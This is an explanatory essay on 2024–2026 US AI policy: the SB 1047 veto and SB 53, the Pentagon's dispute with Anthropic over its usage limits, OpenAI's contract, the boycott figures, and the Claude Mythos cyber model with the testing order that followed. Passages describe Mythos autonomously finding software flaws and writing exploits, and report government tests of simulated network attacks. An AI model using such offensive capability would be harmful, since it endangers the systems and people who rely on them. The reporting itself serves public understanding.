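In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings and was not based on evidence about how AI was developing. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. His message did not mention jail, a ban on open models or companies fleeing the state.

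Newsom's point about size was fair. The state could have updated the computing threshold, but not the $100 million one. That December the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of a model that rivalled leading American ones. Newsom thought the bill covered too few developers, whereas the investors had complained that it covered too many. Senator Wiener's office pointed out that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

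Newsom may have had reasons for the veto beyond those he stated. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, and Newsom began the argument in his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Twelve days earlier, at a Salesforce conference, he had publicly worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. The online dispute probably helped the bill's opponents by recruiting founders and supplying arguments to Pelosi and others. But OpenAI, a16z and the trade groups would have fought the bill without it, and they had sound objections as well as false ones. If everyone had described the bill accurately, Newsom would probably still have vetoed it, though with less political cover.

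### Amodei's account, and SB 53

Amodei gave his explanation in a post on X, online by December 6, 2026, replying to a critic of Anthropic's record on regulation. He argued that social media had misled the bill's supporters about its chances. He also said the bill was too strong and had become a tribal cause online, which helped create a lasting coalition against any regulation of AI. The Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) describes Anthropic's approach as pragmatic. The company had wanted the strictest rules that could realistically pass, and both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had attacked it for that. Lawfare reported that earlier in 2026 Amodei had similarly blamed "sensationalistic social media accounts" for bringing the least sensible voices to the top of the AI debate.

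The votes don't support the first part of his explanation very well. Supporters who expected the bill to pass were right about both houses, and it failed because Newsom vetoed it. If social media misled them, it was about whether he would sign it.

The claim about the coalition is more plausible. Y Combinator took no public position on the bill before June 2024, and a year later a16z and OpenAI were still arguing against state rules. But the trade groups had opposed the bill since February. Andreessen had also published a manifesto in October 2023 that listed "risk management" among the enemies of progress. A milder bill would have faced some of the same opponents. Amodei was also defending Anthropic's decision to seek a weaker bill, so he had an interest in concluding that the stronger one did harm.

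On the day of the veto, SB 1047's three sponsors said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. They were consoling their own side, but later events partly support their claim. Newsom appointed a working group on frontier models, with Li among its leaders, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025) traces the new bill back to SB 1047 and the veto. SB 53 passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047.

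SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk partly as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audits and no new liability for harm a model causes. OpenAI still asked Newsom to let companies comply with federal standards instead, and a16z suggested that some California AI bills might be unconstitutional, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*.

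Amodei can point to SB 53 as proof that a modest bill could become law, and Wiener's allies can reply that nobody would have written it without the fight over the stronger SB 1047. Both may be right. SB 53 was also weakened before it passed. SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported dangers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed the group of people it protects and weakened the safeguards that critics had asked for.

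## The Pentagon contracts of Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026

In early 2026 OpenAI amended a contract with the Pentagon within three days, after users and some of its own employees accused it of taking work that Anthropic had refused on principle. California's legislators, by comparison, had spent months amending SB 1047 under pressure from its critics. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's amendments but did not change its position on Anthropic, and that dispute went to the courts.

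### Two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use and accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended publicly on February 26. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

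Amodei would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans. Agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he wrote that AI could assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would not have prevented that. He also refused to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he objected because today's models were not dependable enough to power them.

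Two days earlier Amodei had met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. According to the undisputed account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth praised Claude, called Anthropic's concerns understandable and gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied in his statement that Claude could hardly be both a security risk and essential to national security.

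### Government by post

At 3:47 p.m. that Friday, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, though the Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said on X that he was directing the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

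Agencies treated the two social media posts as orders. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. On Monday the Treasury secretary announced his department's withdrawal by reposting Trump. Hegseth did not sign the formal determination until March 3, four days after the posts, relying on a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael had dated the day before.

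Late on the same Friday, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman had supported Anthropic's two limits earlier that week, so the timing looked bad. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he took questions on X on Saturday night and conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". He said he had wanted to calm a fight that threatened the whole industry, and he called the action against Anthropic a very bad decision. On Monday he shared on X a post he had written for employees, in which he said that OpenAI shouldn't have hurried the announcement out on Friday and that the result "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI published new contract terms the same day.

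The popular account by then was that Anthropic had stood up to the military and OpenAI had sold out. It left out that Anthropic had already accepted terms that allowed offensive cyber operations, and that the military was reportedly using Claude in its strikes on Iran, which began that weekend. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a protest of about three dozen people outside OpenAI's offices on the Tuesday. Some protesters could quote details of the contract, while others had seen only a headline or two. Their complaints ranged from data centres' water use to human extinction, and several said they were already loyal to Claude.

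### What the boycott numbers count

The most repeated figure was a 295% rise in ChatGPT uninstalls, from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) shows that the figure compares American uninstalls on Saturday, February 28, with those on the day before, so uninstalls nearly quadrupled in a day. Lee gives no absolute number, and the percentage alone doesn't show how many people left. Over the first four days, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level of the previous month.

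The same data show a much smaller change in use. The number of Americans opening the app fell 13% on Saturday and a further 5% on Sunday. Much of that drop was probably the usual weekend decline, since the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. On Monday ChatGPT's worldwide daily users rose 3%.

Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that Saturday. The ranking measures recent downloads, and Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. Claude had already climbed from 124th on January 28 to roughly the twenties by February 22, before Hegseth set his deadline, and the dispute caused the rest of the rise.

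The QuitGPT campaign's own totals are the weakest evidence. Activists started the campaign before the contract, after public records revealed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported about 17,000 pledges in the campaign's early weeks. On March 2, *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported a claim of more than 1.5 million people, which the campaign later raised to 2.5 million and then four million.

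These totals include people who cancelled a subscription, people who pledged to stop using the app and people who only shared a post about the boycott. TechRounder traced the 2.5 million to the campaign's website, where the organisers say they estimated it from signatures, share counts and app data, so someone who signed and then shared the page might be counted twice. Much of the total predates the contract. In *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a forum discussion online by February 27, a commenter already put the figure above 1.2 million. By the campaign's own figures, the weekend of the contract added about 300,000. Even 2.5 million would be less than 0.3% of the more than 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

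### Whether users came back

If ChatGPT's user base shrank at all, it did so only briefly. *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* (Bonifield, 2026) reported Sensor Tower data from the spring in which the user base was still growing, though more slowly than before. Uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, partly because more people had the app to delete.

ChatGPT's market share did not recover, but it had been falling before the contract. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put it at 38.7% of daily American users of the leading chatbot apps in March, the fourth monthly decline in a row. It had been almost 52% six months earlier and 45.3% in January, before the dispute came to a head. By April it had lost about seven more points, falling somewhat faster than before, and stood at 38.1%. Claude's share rose from 1.5% in January to about 4% in February, 10% in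 March and 13.1% in April.

By another measure, some of Claude's new users may have left. Statcounter, which tracks the visits that chatbots send to other websites, found that Claude's share of those visits more than doubled in March, then slipped from 2.91% to 2.66% in April. The Apptopia and Statcounter findings could both be right, because Apptopia counts people opening a phone app and Statcounter counts clicks on links.

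The best-known study of such a campaign concerns Goya, a Latin American food brand in the United States whose chief executive praised Trump in July 2020. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters called for a "buycott", urging people to buy more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) used household purchase records to measure the effect on sales. The boycott dominated social media and news coverage, yet sales rose 22% overall and 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. Latino shoppers, Goya's core customers, did not significantly cut their purchases. The overall gain vanished within three weeks because the new buyers did not keep buying. SciTechDaily adds that a modest boycott effect in heavily Democratic counties lasted up to eight weeks.

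Someone reading posts in July 2020 would have predicted the wrong direction for Goya's sales, while someone reading them in March 2026 would have got the direction right but the size badly wrong. Claude's gain lasted at least two months, far longer than Goya's, probably in part because customers who left ChatGPT could get much the same service elsewhere. In the Harvard Business Review, the Goya researchers noted that people switched more readily in canned beans, where brands are much alike, than in Goya's distinctive spice blends. Chatbots are more like canned beans in this respect, and Claude had just added a feature for importing a user's history from rival products. These figures also don't show how many people moved in protest and how many tried Claude because it was in the news and liked it.

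### The contract before and after

Altman's critics had found a gap in the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the original wording the company released on February 28 and the clauses it added on March 2.

| Subject | Wording released February 28 | After March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as existing law provides | No intentional domestic surveillance |
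| Personal data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking of Americans with it |
| Military intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency | Not excluded | Excluded without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The second row matters most, because purchased data was the example Amodei had used. On Saturday Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, had told questioners that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", though she said the contract still banned mass domestic surveillance. By Monday the ban also covered the use of such data. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reported that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law &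 AI, called the new surveillance wording a significant improvement.

The wording is still open to dispute. It forbids "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, but according to the court record, one of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The exclusion of intelligence agencies doesn't appear in the two published clauses, though OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed it.

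Bullock observed that the additions did not address the concern about weapons and were not presented as doing so. The original clause protects only as far as Pentagon policy requires human control, and he had pointed out over the weekend that the Pentagon can change its policies whenever it wants. OpenAI disagreed, arguing that the contract fixes the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The company also said it would run the models only in the cloud, behind its own filters and with its own cleared staff involved, and argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Cloud-only deployment is a real obstacle for a drone that has lost its connection, but less obviously one for a weapon that receives its targets over a network.

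Outsiders cannot settle these points. Bullock said that nobody could judge the limits without the whole contract, and OpenAI said government rules barred it from publishing a contract for a classified system. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the changes dealt with the original gap but that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

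The outcry pushed OpenAI to fix a fault that its own staff came to acknowledge, so it did not distort the company's decision in any obvious way. Altman might have fixed the fault anyway in a slower negotiation, as he roughly admitted when he said he had rushed.

### Customers, staff and rivals

Customers gave OpenAI a reason to worry, but the company had at most a weekend of figures when Altman went back to Michael within three days. Altman did notice those figures. Landymore's *Sam Altman in Damage Control Mode* reports that when a user on X asked whether he was happy that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in the App Store, he answered "No".

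Employees had organised before OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract. More than 100 Google workers wrote to their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on February 26 asking for limits like Anthropic's. Almost 500 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal, by Townhall's count. After OpenAI signed, two of its researchers publicly criticised the deal. Leo Gao called the extra restrictions "window dressing", and Aidan McLaughlin wrote that he did not think the deal was worth it, in a post with nearly 500,000 views. Other staff wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and report back.

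Staff probably influenced Altman more than customers did. He addressed his apology to staff first, and Kahn thought part of the weekend's messaging was meant to reassure them. Amodei made the same claim more harshly in an internal memo, writing that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it "cared about placating employees". Amodei was a competitor writing on a difficult day, and he apologised for the memo's tone after it leaked. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, still resigned over the deal on March 7, five days after the company amended it.

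Anthropic and OpenAI put pressure on each other in opposite directions. Anthropic's refusal gave critics a standard to hold OpenAI to, including on the clause about purchased data. But Hegseth had told Amodei at the February 24 meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and when OpenAI signed three days later, it showed that he could replace Claude. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the companies could have closed ranks but had instead let the administration play them off against one another. They closed ranks only over the label, which OpenAI opposed. A trade group that included OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon also said it was concerned about the label.

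The Pentagon was losing Claude and wanted a replacement, so it had its own reason to accept OpenAI's changes. An official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute with Anthropic had never been about mass surveillance (*OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, 2026).

### Why Hegseth did not change course

None of this changed the government's position on Anthropic, although a settlement looked possible for a few days. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". Anthropic received its formal notice that day. Amodei's memo also leaked on March 4, including a line that Anthropic had not given Trump "dictator-style praise". The leak may have hurt the talks, but it can't explain the determination, which Hegseth had already signed.

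Hegseth had no customers to lose and was not recruiting from among people who admired Anthropic. Trump had also presented the dispute to his supporters as a fight with the left, although Republicans rated Anthropic almost as highly as Democrats did in that spring's Axios Harris poll.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. The older law, passed after Congress grew worried in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The other, from 2018, is broader. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the case under the older law and suspended the government's actions on March 26. The federal appeals court in Washington, which alone can review decisions under the 2018 law, refused to suspend the government's actions on April 8. It weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the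 military during a war.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Michael had written that the company might disable Claude during an operation or hide a back door in it. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The government's remaining argument was about "trust", and Michael had justified his distrust partly by Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public. She noted that nobody in government had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement.

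If Lin is right, the public statement that won Anthropic users also turned a disagreement over contract terms, which both sides had conducted politely by email, into a federal ban. Critics of Lin's ruling think she underestimated the Pentagon's problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a reply from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

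The appeals court was closer to Thayer's view, upholding the label under the 2018 law by two votes to one on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a full account of the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions. On free speech, the majority found that Hegseth had excluded the company because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

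Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", as requiring deliberate deception, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and being treated as a national security threat.

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They disagree about why Hegseth acted. Lin relied heavily on what Hegseth and Trump had posted, and the majority on the contract term. The judges also disagreed about what follows from the fact that nobody can fully inspect these models. Lin saw it as no reason to single out Claude. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas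 in the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, and she and Katsas both suggested that its unpredictability could justify the Pentagon's caution.

The label probably isn't a policy distortion as defined for the other episodes, even if it was unlawful, because learning the facts did not change Hegseth's mind. He refused to reconsider it on June 3, after Anthropic had answered the Pentagon's case in writing. Lin struck down the sweeping ban that he and Trump had announced in their posts, along with the label under the older law, but the 2018 label still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

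On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counted three major cases since 2018 in which that court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, and expected it to rehear Anthropic's case. When Morse wrote on November 20, the judges had not decided.

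## Claude Mythos and the White House order on AI testing, 2026

Anthropic was still suing the government over the Pentagon's label when it announced, on April 7, 2026, that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not offer to the public. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Officials, bankers and billionaires spent the next eight weeks arguing about how dangerous the model was and what the government should do about it. Donald Trump, who had revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office, then signed a testing order of his own.

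### What Anthropic announced

An attacker needs a flaw in a program and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash a machine or take it over. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos could find flaws and write exploits with almost no human guidance. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

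Anthropic described three examples of flaws that Mythos had found and the software's makers had since fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Mythos had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

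Anthropic argued that other developers, some of them less careful, would soon have similar models, and that defenders needed a head start. It therefore gave Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

Outsiders could check the flaws that software makers had fixed. For many of the rest, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints it could later use to prove that it had known the details in April. People deciding that week how worried to be could not confirm for themselves that there were thousands of flaws.

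### A meeting on the same day

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos. Reports of the meeting appeared on Thursday, April 9, but accounts differ on when it took place. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) places it on Tuesday, April 7, as does a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Other accounts give April 8. *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, says only that it was that week.

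If the meeting took place on April 7, Bessent and Powell were not reacting to public alarm, which had hardly had time to develop. Anthropic had been discussing the model with American officials before it told the public. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026) reports that these included the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Many of the bankers were also already in Washington for a trade group's event, so the meeting was easier to arrange than the word "summoned" suggests.

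Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own choice. Both accounts could be true, but they differ on who would decide when to lift the restriction.

Canada's central bank, finance department and largest banks discussed Mythos on Friday, April 10. *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, cited a person who said the meeting was an exchange of information, not a response to an imminent attack. The banking regulator said it planned no short-term changes to its guidelines.

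The *Financial Times* reported on April 12 that British regulators were holding urgent talks with the government's cybersecurity agency, according to The Standard's *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic latest AI model*. The banks' involvement was more routine, because the Bank of England had put Mythos on the agenda for the next meetings of a standing group on the industry's resilience, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026). The group met on April 22 and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

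On May 15 the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned firms in a joint statement on the FCA's website that current AI models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, at greater speed and lower cost. A note at the end explained that the authorities did not intend to introduce new expectations. Headlines about crisis meetings had suggested something more drastic. In both countries officials told banks to take the threat seriously but did not change the rules.

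### Danger or marketing

Sceptics responded within two days. On April 9 Yann LeCun, the AI pioneer who had opposed SB 1047, dismissed the "Mythos drama" as "BS from self-delusion" in a post that NewsX's *Mythos drama Meta AI chief scientist Yann LeCun comments on Mythos AI* reproduced. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, said on a podcast that Anthropic was skilled at "scaring people" when it launched products. The essay *Against Credulous AI Hype* suggested that Anthropic might be building excitement for an unfinished model before selling shares to the public. OpenAI had faced similar suspicion in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse.

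Some of the doubters knew the field well. In *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier called the fear mostly "marketing hype" and said that many smaller models were just as capable. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs use, also thought the claims were primarily marketing. *curl Creator Dismisses Anthropic's Mythos AI as Overhyped* quotes him as adding that AI tools in general were far better than older tools at finding security flaws.

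On the other side, the independent developer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction sounded necessary to him (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026). Barclays chief executive C. S. Venkatakrishnan told the BBC that the threat was serious and that banks had to fix the exposed weaknesses quickly. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey was more careful and spoke of what the consequence "could be".

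Both stories can be true. Anthropic clearly benefited, since the heads of the largest American banks were discussing its product and several banks soon began testing it. The company also gave up the revenue from selling its best model widely. Neither the benefit nor the lost revenue shows whether the flaws existed.

The sceptics also made two different claims. If Mythos was weaker than Anthropic said, officials had less to worry about, but if smaller models could do the same, as Schneier said, they had more to worry about, because anyone could get hold of those models. Whether smaller models could match Mythos depends partly on the task they were given, since recognising a flaw in a passage that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

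### What independent tests showed

The best early evidence of Mythos's cyber capabilities came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded 73% of the time.

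The harder kind of test simulates an attack on a whole company network. One simulation has 32 steps, from first scouting the network to controlling it, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos failed a second simulation, based on industrial control systems.

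These networks had no defenders watching them, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access to the network, but it couldn't say whether well-defended systems were at risk. A week after the announcement, Willison took the results as support for Anthropic's claims. He was right about the model's skill at finding flaws, but the test did not show that Mythos could break into a large bank.

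The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, thought the improvement was only incremental, because Mythos scored 83.1% on a standard security benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. But the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. The institute's trend figures partly support Newport, since they show AI getting better at hacking quickly before Mythos. In November 2025 the institute estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months.

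The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that by May both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had gone well past the faster estimate. A newer version of Mythos completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The danger was real, but it was not limited to one model for long, as Anthropic had predicted.

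The institute ran Mythos against simulated systems, so its results can't confirm Anthropic's count of the flaws the model had found in real software. Anthropic promised in April to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the fixes it could disclose. In October it widened access by letting qualified security professionals apply for one of three tiers, all of which include its most capable models.

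### From Biden's order to an abandoned signing

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had required developers of powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. A month after Trump revoked it, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its testing institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

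In early May 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a formal government review of new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* adds that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before, and that some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them. The same week Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models.

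The White House was already exercising control over Mythos by opposing Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. While the government defended the Pentagon's label in court, other officials were working out how agencies could get around the label and use Mythos.

Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* describes a security framework that the White House cyber office was drafting, and one of its two anonymous sources said the work had begun before Mythos. The framework was narrower than the order Trump signed in June. It would have had the Pentagon test models that federal, state and local governments used, whereas the order concerned models that companies were about to release to others. The report shows that some officials were worried about AI security before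 April, but not that they would have sought early access to every powerful new model without Mythos.

Officials disagreed in public about how far to go. Hassett suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, replied on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies competed to run the testing.

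The White House sent companies a draft order late on Tuesday, May 19, and invited their chief executives to a signing on Thursday. About three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air, the White House canceled it. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Sacks had spoken to Trump, on Wednesday night by one account and on Thursday morning by another. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called too. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, writes that Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. Sacks then told Trump that voluntary testing would work as a licence in practice, and that a later president could make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had favoured the order.

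Some of the coverage made the draft sound stricter than it was. SiliconANGLE reported that companies would submit models "at least 90 days" before release, but the draft allowed them to offer access for up to 90 days. Sources also differ in how they attribute a criticism of the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, quote an unnamed source who called it "just something doomers wanted", while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the same words to Sacks.

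### The two texts

Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days after the abandoned ceremony, and did not hold a new one. Someone had leaked the draft to the press, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full, so anyone can compare it with the signed version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

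Both texts direct agencies to strengthen their own defences and create a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate finding and fixing flaws. Both tell the National Security Agency (NSA) to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access to those models and help it choose the "trusted partners" who receive them next. The government's access period comes before release to these partners, not before release to the public, a distinction several summaries missed.

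The main change shortened that period from up to 90 days to up to 30. The signed text also names the commerce secretary among the officials to consult, where the draft had named only the head of a standards agency within the Commerce Department. Both versions contain the same licensing clause, which says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A provision on hiring cybersecurity staff, which The Washington Times described as new, was also in the draft.

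Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with the shorter period, the voluntary framework and the restriction to advanced models, citing a source familiar with the talks. It also says that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the bar on licensing. Of these provisions, only the period changed between the leaked draft and the signed order. Sacks may have won the other points earlier in May, which would explain why he reportedly had no objection to the draft at first. The phone call itself led to a twelve-day delay and the shorter period.

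The ninety-day window was long for this industry, and a laboratory that took part would fall behind one that did not. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group sceptical of regulation, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite this as a reason to doubt that the testers could keep up. They still supported the draft because they thought cancelling it would leave officials to bargain for access in private, with no settled process for emergencies.

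Senator Bernie Sanders said the signed order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a win for the "military-industrial complex". The Washington research centre CSIS concluded in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that Mythos had changed the administration's approach very little, since most large developers were already letting the Commerce Department test their models. The newsletter Transformer argued in *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* that the models' capabilities had mattered more than the industry's direct access to the president.

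Accounts of the order differed because they compared it with different things. It was a large change of mind from January 2025, when Trump cancelled the only federal reporting requirement, but a retreat from the licensing that Hassett had proposed a few weeks earlier. Unlike Biden's order, which had compelled companies to hand over test results, Trump's required nothing of them.

### After the signature

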